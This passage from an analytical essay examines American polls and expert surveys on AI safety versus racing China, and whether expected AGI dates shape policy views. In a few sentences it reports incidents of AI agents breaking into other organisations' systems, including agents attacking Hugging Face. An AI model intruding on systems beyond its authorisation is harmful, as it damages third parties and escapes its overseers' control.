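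There are also more ordinary reasons for the difference. In the nine months between the polls, American companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and Trump publicly opposed slowing down. How pollsters treat undecided people matters too. Fox interviewed most of its respondents by telephone, and only 1 percent said they didn't know. Napolitan News Service surveyed people online, and 23 percent said they weren't sure. If Fox's interviewers had encouraged people to say they had no opinion, support for careful development might well have fallen below 80 percent.

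Change Research's result is harder to reconcile with Politico's, because both pollsters mentioned falling behind. But they asked about different policies. Change Research offered stricter rules, which might require a company to secure its facilities and test its models without delaying it much, whereas Politico's "slow down" implies a delay. Someone who thinks good rules cause little delay could accept stricter rules but reject slowing down.

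### Raising China halfway through a poll

America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. It then asked the same people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and repeated the question.

| | Before China came up | After |
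|---|---|---|
| Limit AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI rapidly | 19% | 33% |
| Neither | 15% | 17% |

After respondents heard the argument, support for rapid development rose by 14 points and support for limits fell by 16, but respondents still preferred limits by a wide margin. At the start, 19 percent wanted speed, the same share as in Fox's poll, even though Fox's question mentioned China. A brief mention of China may influence people less than a few minutes spent thinking about a rival's victory.

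The design probably exaggerates the effect. When an interviewer asks the same question twice with an argument in between, some respondents will guess that they are supposed to change their answer. Others will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which reduces the measured effect. It would be better to split the sample at random, raise China with only one half and compare the two. The project gives no field date or sample size. Its page describes the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as the policy that might lead to restrictions, so the poll is probably several years old.

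The project has an interest in the result, since its page gives advice on "how to use this data" and recommends citing the Chinese threat to soften support for restrictions. The remaining 50 percent is more convincing because an organisation that wanted to show the argument's power found that it could not win over a majority.

The poll also appears to contradict Napolitan's. In the project's results, 43 percent agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development in America. In Napolitan's, the same percentage said that limited regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead. Part of the difference is emotional, since "Chinese Communist Party" is a more alarming phrase than "countries like China". But a consistent person could also agree with both statements. Suppose she puts the harm from a Chinese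 lead at 10 and the harm from lightly regulated AI at 5, and thinks strict rules have a one in five chance of giving China the lead. The expected harm from the rules is then:

0.2 × 10 = 2

That is less than 5, so she still wants the rules even though she fears China more. She would change her mind if someone persuaded her that the rules were more than 50 percent likely to make America lose its lead. Campaigners who only tell her how bad a Chinese victory would be are therefore focusing on the wrong number, because they don't address that probability.

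The same poll shows that it would be hard to persuade Americans to support an agreement. Seventy-four percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Only 4 percent trusted the Party a great deal to comply.

### An experiment in seven countries

People asked a direct question can see which answer sounds responsible. A conjoint experiment partly avoids this problem by asking them to choose between made-up proposals that differ in several ways at once. A computer sets each proposal's features at random, and researchers then work out how much each feature affected the choices.

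Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, of whom 2,012 were American. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features with two versions:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms
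- **Level:** national or international

Each respondent made nine choices between proposed AI rules, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. One choice might be between a national safety rule written by the government and an international innovation rule written by technology firms. If a respondent picks the first, we can't tell whether she did so because of its purpose, its author or its level. But across more than 100,000 choices, safety proposals had government authors about as often as innovation proposals did, and the other features were similarly balanced. The effects of author and level therefore cancel out, so any difference in how often people chose safety and innovation proposals comes from the purpose.

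Safety proposals won 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. The effects of author and level were only about a quarter as large. The 12 points understate how people chose when safety and innovation competed directly, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In those pairs one safety proposal beat another, or one innovation proposal did, so they count as 50 percent. If *s* is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then:

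0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × s = 0.56

This gives an *s* of about 60 percent. The United States had one of the strongest preferences, so the American figure is probably somewhat higher. The result in China was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

Safety therefore won by a clear margin, but a much smaller one than in the Fox poll. The researchers presented innovation more fairly. Before each set of choices, respondents read about the risks and also about benefits such as economic growth in the workplace or an advantage on the battlefield. About four in ten chose innovation. They were still choosing regulation, because every proposal was for some kind of regulation. Even the less popular proposals scored above the middle of the approval scale.

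The experiment can't show how much Americans would give up to stay ahead of China, because no proposal mentioned China. Researchers could measure this by adding a fourth feature, such as whether the United States would end up a year ahead or six months behind. If a safety purpose then raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 points, the typical respondent would accept falling behind for the sake of safety if falling behind lowered that chance by only 5 points, but not if it lowered it by 20. Researchers could also vary the length of the lead to find where opinion changes.

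Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Being on the left or the right made no difference to which kind of regulation people wanted. Respondents with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Many of the people who decide AI policy belong to that group, so the people they know may give them a misleading idea of how much the public values innovation.

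### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats differ much more on leading in AI than on safeguards. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said leading was extremely or very important. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But the two parties gave similar ratings to keeping AI under human control. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May about priorities for AI, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public interest first.

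Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the "relative lack of partisan polarization" on AI striking when Americans disagree along party lines about almost everything else. The China argument could end this, since Politico reported that Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of other countries. Change Research's two polls may show the beginning of a shift. In March 2025, most Republicans supported stricter rules, but for April 2026, Swartz claims only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. However, the second question named China and the first did not, so the wording alone could explain the change.

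Napolitan's poll is an exception, because Republicans (48 percent) were more likely than Democrats (42 percent) to call limited regulation the bigger risk. Its question was about letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, and some Republicans may distrust technology companies more than they dislike rules. The difference could also be chance, since the sample included only a few hundred voters from each party.

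Voters are divided over whether to work with other countries on regulating AI. In Fox's May poll, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with others and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. American respondents in the conjoint experiment also had no clear preference between national and international rules. A president who proposed slowing down together with China would therefore start with a divided public, most of whom would probably expect China to cheat.

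Age divides people at least as sharply as party. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 56 percent told Pew that leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Only 23 percent of Generation Z respondents to America's New Majority Project thought a Chinese lead was a greater risk than rapid development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were also more likely than the oldest voters to favour a careful approach. Older people who remember the Cold War may find a race with a communist rival more natural, while young people have more working years ahead in which AI could take their jobs. CBS News found that optimism about AI in general didn't closely follow age or party, but that people who expected job losses tended to be more pessimistic.

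### How many would accept light regulation to stay ahead

In the polls that come closest to offering light regulation in exchange for the lead, a minority chose it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. In Napolitan's, 33 percent thought strict regulation was the bigger risk. The same percentage wanted rapid development after America's New Majority Project had raised the Chinese threat. The questions differ too much to average the results, but they suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans would accept light regulation to stay ahead. A larger share, perhaps half if Politico is right, would refuse a slowdown, including people who want strict rules that cause little delay.

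Only 11 percent of voters told Fox in December 2025 that AI should not be regulated, but 28 percent trusted the technology industry most to regulate it, more than chose any other body. If self-regulation counts as permissive policy, up to 39 percent gave a permissive answer. That figure may overstate support, because voters who distrust Congress, the president and their state government can name the industry without trusting it much. In the conjoint experiment, Americans preferred rules from government authorities to rules from technology firms.

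Like the May 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, two later polls found support for both holding China back and regulating American companies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed. In March 2025, Change Research found majorities for both slowing China's AI development and stricter rules at home. Voters can have both as long as denying China technology works. If it fails, those who now want both will have to decide which they want more, and the polls that present a trade-off are the best guide to what they would choose.

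Politicians may still ignore these preferences, because voters worry more about other issues than about AI. When Fox asked about ten national concerns in December 2025, AI ranked eighth. 63 percent were extremely or very concerned about it, compared with 90 percent for inflation. Neither party has much support on AI to lose to the other yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. If a candidate did lose votes over AI, it would probably be because of jobs rather than China.

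Most of these polls did not ask respondents when they expected AGI. A voter may have chosen careful development because they thought AGI was two years away and frightening, or because they thought it would never come and there was no hurry. Pollsters would have recorded the same answer in either case. Asking about concern wouldn't solve the problem, because a person can worry about chatbots taking jobs this year without expecting AGI.

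## Whether the expected date itself changes people's views

No published study appears to have measured or tried to change people's AGI timelines and also asked them whether the United States should race China. So nobody can say with much confidence whether people who come to expect AGI sooner become keener to race, to slow down, or neither.

The closest experiment gave people different dates but asked about jobs, and an older one asked about an arms race with China but mentioned no dates. Surveys of security and foreign policy specialists give some evidence of what people with fairly short timelines want, though a survey taken once can't show whether their timelines are the reason.

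The best experiment so far gives little support to the argument, made in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, that policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation if people expect AGI in the next five years. That forum post discusses the 2023 survey in which the median American expected AGI within two years.

### Forecasts of 2026, 2030 and 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group received no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work, and gave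 their views on several policies.

The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the fourth, which had not, they found more worry about unemployment but no change in policy preferences. Reading that experts expect AI to take jobs seems to have worried people slightly, but it generally made no difference whether the forecast was for two years away or 36.

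The subheading of UC Merced's news article *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) attributes slightly more worry to the shorter timeline, but the text below it reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Even if the text is right, that would not show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. For example, if the 2060 forecast had raised worry by 5 points and the 2026 forecast by 3, each with a margin of error of 4, only the first increase would be statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between them could easily be chance.

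Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. This matters for AGI too, because a forecast's date can only change someone's policy views if they believe it. UC Merced reports that people who read about rapid progress thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but that the forecasts did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. Reading one paragraph about 2026 doesn't make someone believe Aschenbrenner's timeline, so the experiment can't show what policies people would want if they did believe it.

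Each group had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, but will probably miss a difference of four. Menon and Zhang's questions may have been more sensitive, but their result is still better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

Two of the policies bear slightly on the choice between racing and slowing down. Limits on automation would slow the use of AI, while more funding for AI research might speed up its development. But neither question was about China, and people's reasons for wanting the policies may not apply to competition with China. A teacher may want retraining no matter when her job disappears, whereas the case for racing depends on reaching AGI before a rival does. Americans may also have firmer opinions about China than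 about basic income, which would make their views on China even harder to change.

The 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. Here too the number of years made almost no difference, with 21 percent agreeing for a horizon of 10 years and 22 percent for horizons of 20 and 50 years. This puzzled the researchers, who would have expected people to foresee more disruption further ahead. However, the survey varied the period respondents thought about, not the date on which advanced AI would arrive.

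### The 2018 arms-race experiment

The same survey tested arguments about competition with China. As Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, all respondents first read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the two countries. About a quarter of them read nothing further. The rest read one of three messages:

- **Staying ahead:** The government should invest much more in AI and work with technology companies. A leaked memo from a White House security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
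- **War risks:** A race could cause catastrophic accidents, because both countries might deploy military AI they could not control. Elon Musk called such competition the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be disastrous but could also benefit the world if people managed it properly.

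Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Message | Invest more in military AI: agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
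| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Staying ahead | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The researchers found that only the war-risks message changed opinion, and that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. A reader might think that support had fallen from 49 percent to about 36, but it fell only to 46. The 27 percent appears to refer to the average score on a scale from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". Using the published answers, and giving people who didn't know the overall average as the researchers did, the score falls from 0.613 to 0.446:

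(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 = 0.27

That is a fall of about a sixth of a point on a scale four points wide. Much of the fall came from fewer people agreeing strongly and more people disagreeing.

Even this small effect may not be real. Three messages and two statements give six comparisons with the group that read no message. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents, yet support for military investment stayed at 50 percent among people who read it. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war frightened people, or Hawking's optimism reassured them, but the difference could also plausibly be due to chance.

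The message about staying ahead did not increase support for military investment, whereas in the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for rapid development rose by 14 points after the pollsters raised the Chinese threat. The two results are compatible because everyone in the 2018 experiment, including those who saw no further message, had already read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured what a longer argument added. It also avoided the problem of asking people the same question twice.

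Respondents' agreement with investing more in military AI was almost unrelated to their agreement with cooperating with China (correlation −0.05). The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports correlations from −0.01 to −0.12 across the groups, with the strongest in the war-risks group. Some respondents may have agreed with whatever statement they read, which would hide part of the conflict between the two views. Even so, placing everyone on a single scale from "race" to "cooperate" would misdescribe many of these people.

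None of the messages mentioned a date, but the same 2,000 people also gave the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence described earlier. The researchers planned to release the data, so an analyst could check whether people who gave earlier dates were more willing to invest in military AI. It would be best to start with the 510 people who read no message, because the forecasting questions come later in the published questionnaire and a warning about world war might have affected other people's forecasts.

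The 2023 AIMS survey offers a similar opportunity. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses it to study who supports slowing down AI and banning some advanced systems. The paper examines whether trust in AI, companies and the government and perceived risk predict support, but not whether the date people expect AGI does. The survey did ask for dates, and its data are public. Either analysis would take little work but would show only a correlation.

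### What security and foreign policy specialists want

Specialists' opinions may matter more than the public's because some specialists advise or run governments. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Almost half had worked at the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President, according to its report *AI and the Future of National Security*. The median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032, and the median date by which respondents were 90 percent confident it would have arrived was 2040.

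As a group, these practitioners expect AGI fairly soon and don't want to rush towards it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the survey, reports that respondents would not choose to prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and that they lean towards caution in balancing speed and safety. Fifty-four percent expect AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

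Survey respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people, and gave the highest chance they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. That limit is close to the threshold in the earlier decision table, at which racing stops being worth the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit.

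Many of these limits must be low. Only 40 percent of respondents thought the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 was 5 percent or more. If the two results cover the same people and period, at least 21 percent thought the chance was below 5 percent but still at or above their limit. They would therefore accept less risk for the sake of leadership than either person in the decision table, one of whom would race at risks of up to 14 percent and the other at up to 26 percent.

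These totals can't be used to tell whether people with shorter timelines are more cautious. At least half the practitioners guessed 2032 or earlier, and 61 percent had reached their limit, so if everyone answered every question, at least 11 percent must be in both groups. If the overlap is that small, most people with early dates are still within their limits, but it could be several times larger. The think tank calls its quantitative analysis "primarily descriptive" and invites other researchers to work with the data.

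Any correlation measured among 111 people would also be imprecise. One between −0.19 and 0.19 would be hard to distinguish from zero. If the measured correlation were 0.3, which is moderate, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.46.

The survey also calls for care because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, supported it. The sample leans towards people who already think about AI, since 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Only 33 percent expected this. She also pointed out that the survey ended just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked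 Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed since.

The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the state of AI in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that respondents considered a US-China agreement the most likely route to binding rules, although more than 80 percent expected governance to remain fragmented. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These are predictions, so an expert could expect an agreement while opposing it. The published takeaways contain no dates for AGI.

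Respondents disagreed about how many actors will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, which may matter more for racing than the date of AGI does. Forty-six percent expected only a few, while 54 percent expected dozens of countries and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the first camp expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, and the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheap to develop. Someone in either camp could expect AGI in 2032. But if dozens of countries will soon have frontier AI, a lasting American lead is much less likely, and there is less to gain from a race.

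In the RAND exercises described earlier, participants' advice did depend on how much time they thought was left. This hints that dates matter to people making decisions, but participants who felt short of time may also have differed from the others in what they feared or whom they trusted.

### How party could create a false link

If a poll found that people with short timelines were more willing to race China, the timelines might not be the cause, because party could influence both views. Suppose that in a poll of 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats, 70 percent of Republicans expect AGI within five years and 70 percent favour racing, while both figures are 30 percent among Democrats. Suppose also that within each party, people who expect AGI soon are no keener to race than people who expect it late. Across the whole sample, people with short timelines would still be more likely to favour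 racing, but only because more of them are Republicans.

| Share who favour racing | Expect AGI within five years | Expect AGI later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 490 of 700 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Democrats | 90 of 300 (30%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| Everyone | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

Overall, Americans who expect AGI soon are 16 points more likely to favour racing, a correlation of 0.16. But convincing every Democrat in the poll that AGI was five years away would not change support for racing.

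Party can also hide a real effect. Suppose the timelines were reversed, so that among 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans expected AGI soon. Suppose also that a short timeline raised support for racing by 10 points in each party, from 60 to 70 percent among Republicans and from 20 to 30 percent among Democrats. Then 420 of the 1,000 people with short timelines would favour racing, compared with 480 of the 1,000 with long ones. In the poll, a short timeline would appear to make people slightly less willing to race, even though it made members of both parties more willing.

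These figures are invented, but party certainly affects one side of the comparison, since Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to say that leading in AI is important. The parties' positions on AI also change over time. In the 2018 survey, Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans of the same age, sex, income and education, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. By autumn 2026, they were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but an analyst using the 2018 data would need to remember that Democrats probably had different views on AI policy then.

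### Other reasons why timelines and policy might go together

Party is easy to measure, so a pollster can compare Republicans with Republicans. Technical experience is a less obvious complication. In 2018, people with computer science or engineering degrees expected high-level machine intelligence slightly later than others did. On average, they saw a 48 percent chance of it by 2028, compared with 55 percent among others. People with programming experience were also more supportive of developing AI. The two groups presumably overlap much, so technical knowledge alone could produce a correlation between expecting later dates and supporting AI development.

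Trust could have the opposite effect. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which uses a large, representative panel of Americans, finds that people with more faith in science worry less about AI and support its development more. If those people also believe the researchers and executives who forecast AGI soon, then people who expect AGI soon will tend to support fast development. Telling the public that AGI is close would not then increase support, because trust would be the cause of both the expectation and the support.

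The expected date may also be a proxy for a broader belief that AI is powerful. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, tested support for six military uses of AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive, contrary to what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful consider it both dangerous and useful in war. They would probably also expect AGI sooner. At the other extreme, the smallest group that Fors Connolly and colleagues identify among Swedes doubted that AI would transform society for better or worse, or didn't care. Such people have little reason to want a race or a treaty, whatever date they give for AGI.

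People's policy preferences may also influence when they expect AGI. Someone who wants to sell chips to China has a reason to welcome forecasts that put AGI decades away, and a company that wants government money has a reason to welcome early ones. This need not be dishonest, because serious forecasts range from the next few years to the second half of the century, and a person can find a respectable one to support almost any policy. The Trump officials who dismissed imminent AGI and promoted chip sales may have reached either opinion first.

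Public statements about timelines are often part of an argument for a policy, so they are a poor measure of what the speaker privately expects. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it, because people also tend to keep their own beliefs consistent with each other. Amodei's policy views changed while his timeline stayed short, so his case shows no simple link in either direction.

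Statistical adjustment can't fully solve this problem. If fear of losing control of AI makes people both expect AGI early and oppose racing, researchers should compare people who are equally afraid. But if expecting AGI early causes the fear, that comparison removes part of the effect they want to measure. The correct analysis depends on whether the fear or the expectation came first, and researchers usually can't tell from a survey that asks about both at once.

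### How to test the effect of the date

A proper test would assign the dates at random, as Menon and Zhang did, and then ask about China. Every group would read the same description of AGI from the same source. Three groups would also see a forecast of 2029, 2040 or 2060, and a fourth would see no date. Without the fourth group, researchers could mistake the effect of hearing about AGI for the effect of hearing that it is near. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, the three forecasts of job losses raised worry when pooled, but earlier dates generally raised it no more than later ones.

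Respondents would then give their own probability that AGI will arrive by certain years, so that researchers could see whether the forecast had changed their minds. If the 2029 forecast raised the share who expect AGI within five years by only 10 points, and support for racing by 2 points, the effect on the people it persuaded would be much larger than it looked:

2 / 10 = 0.20, or 20 points

This calculation works only if the forecast affects support solely by changing when people expect AGI. A forecast that also made AI sound more frightening would violate that condition, so the texts should differ only in the year. The calculation also becomes unreliable when hardly anyone believes the forecast, because it then divides one small, uncertain number by another.

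The questions about China should cover each policy separately, because people combine the policies in different ways. Respondents could judge faster American development, limits on chip sales to China, safety rules for American companies and a joint slowdown, each with a stated drawback, as in the better polls on trade-offs. The near-zero correlation in the 2018 experiment is a good reason not to count support for one policy as opposition to another.

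The expected date is also likely to push people in opposite directions. In the RAND game described earlier, a near AGI strengthens whichever concern is already greater. Suppose half the public mainly fears China, the other half mainly fears losing control of AI, and 50 percent of each half favours racing. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2029 then raises support to 60 percent in the first half and lowers it to 40 percent in the second. The average stays at 50 percent, so a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the date had no effect.

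Menon and Zhang's results on policy could conceivably hide something similar. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they fear before showing them a forecast, since the forecast might change their answers. They should also announce the comparison in advance, so that they can't try dozens of ways of dividing the sample and publish the one that happened to produce a difference.

Such a study would need more people than the earlier ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups on an evenly divided question, it would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 for four groups. The same number would be enough to detect whether the date moved equal halves of the public five points in opposite directions, because the two effects would differ by 10 points. If the date raised support by five points in one half and had no effect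 in the other, detecting that difference would take about four times as many people.

There aren't enough senior security officials in Washington for an experiment on that scale. Researchers could instead follow the same specialists over time. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks a standing panel when it expects AGI, and it could add a few questions about chip controls, domestic rules and a joint slowdown. If members who started expecting AGI sooner then changed their policy views more than members who didn't, that would be better evidence than any single survey. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because events that make people expect AGI sooner often frighten them too. For example, a model that breaks into other companies' systems is evidence both that AI is advancing quickly and that its developers can't control it.
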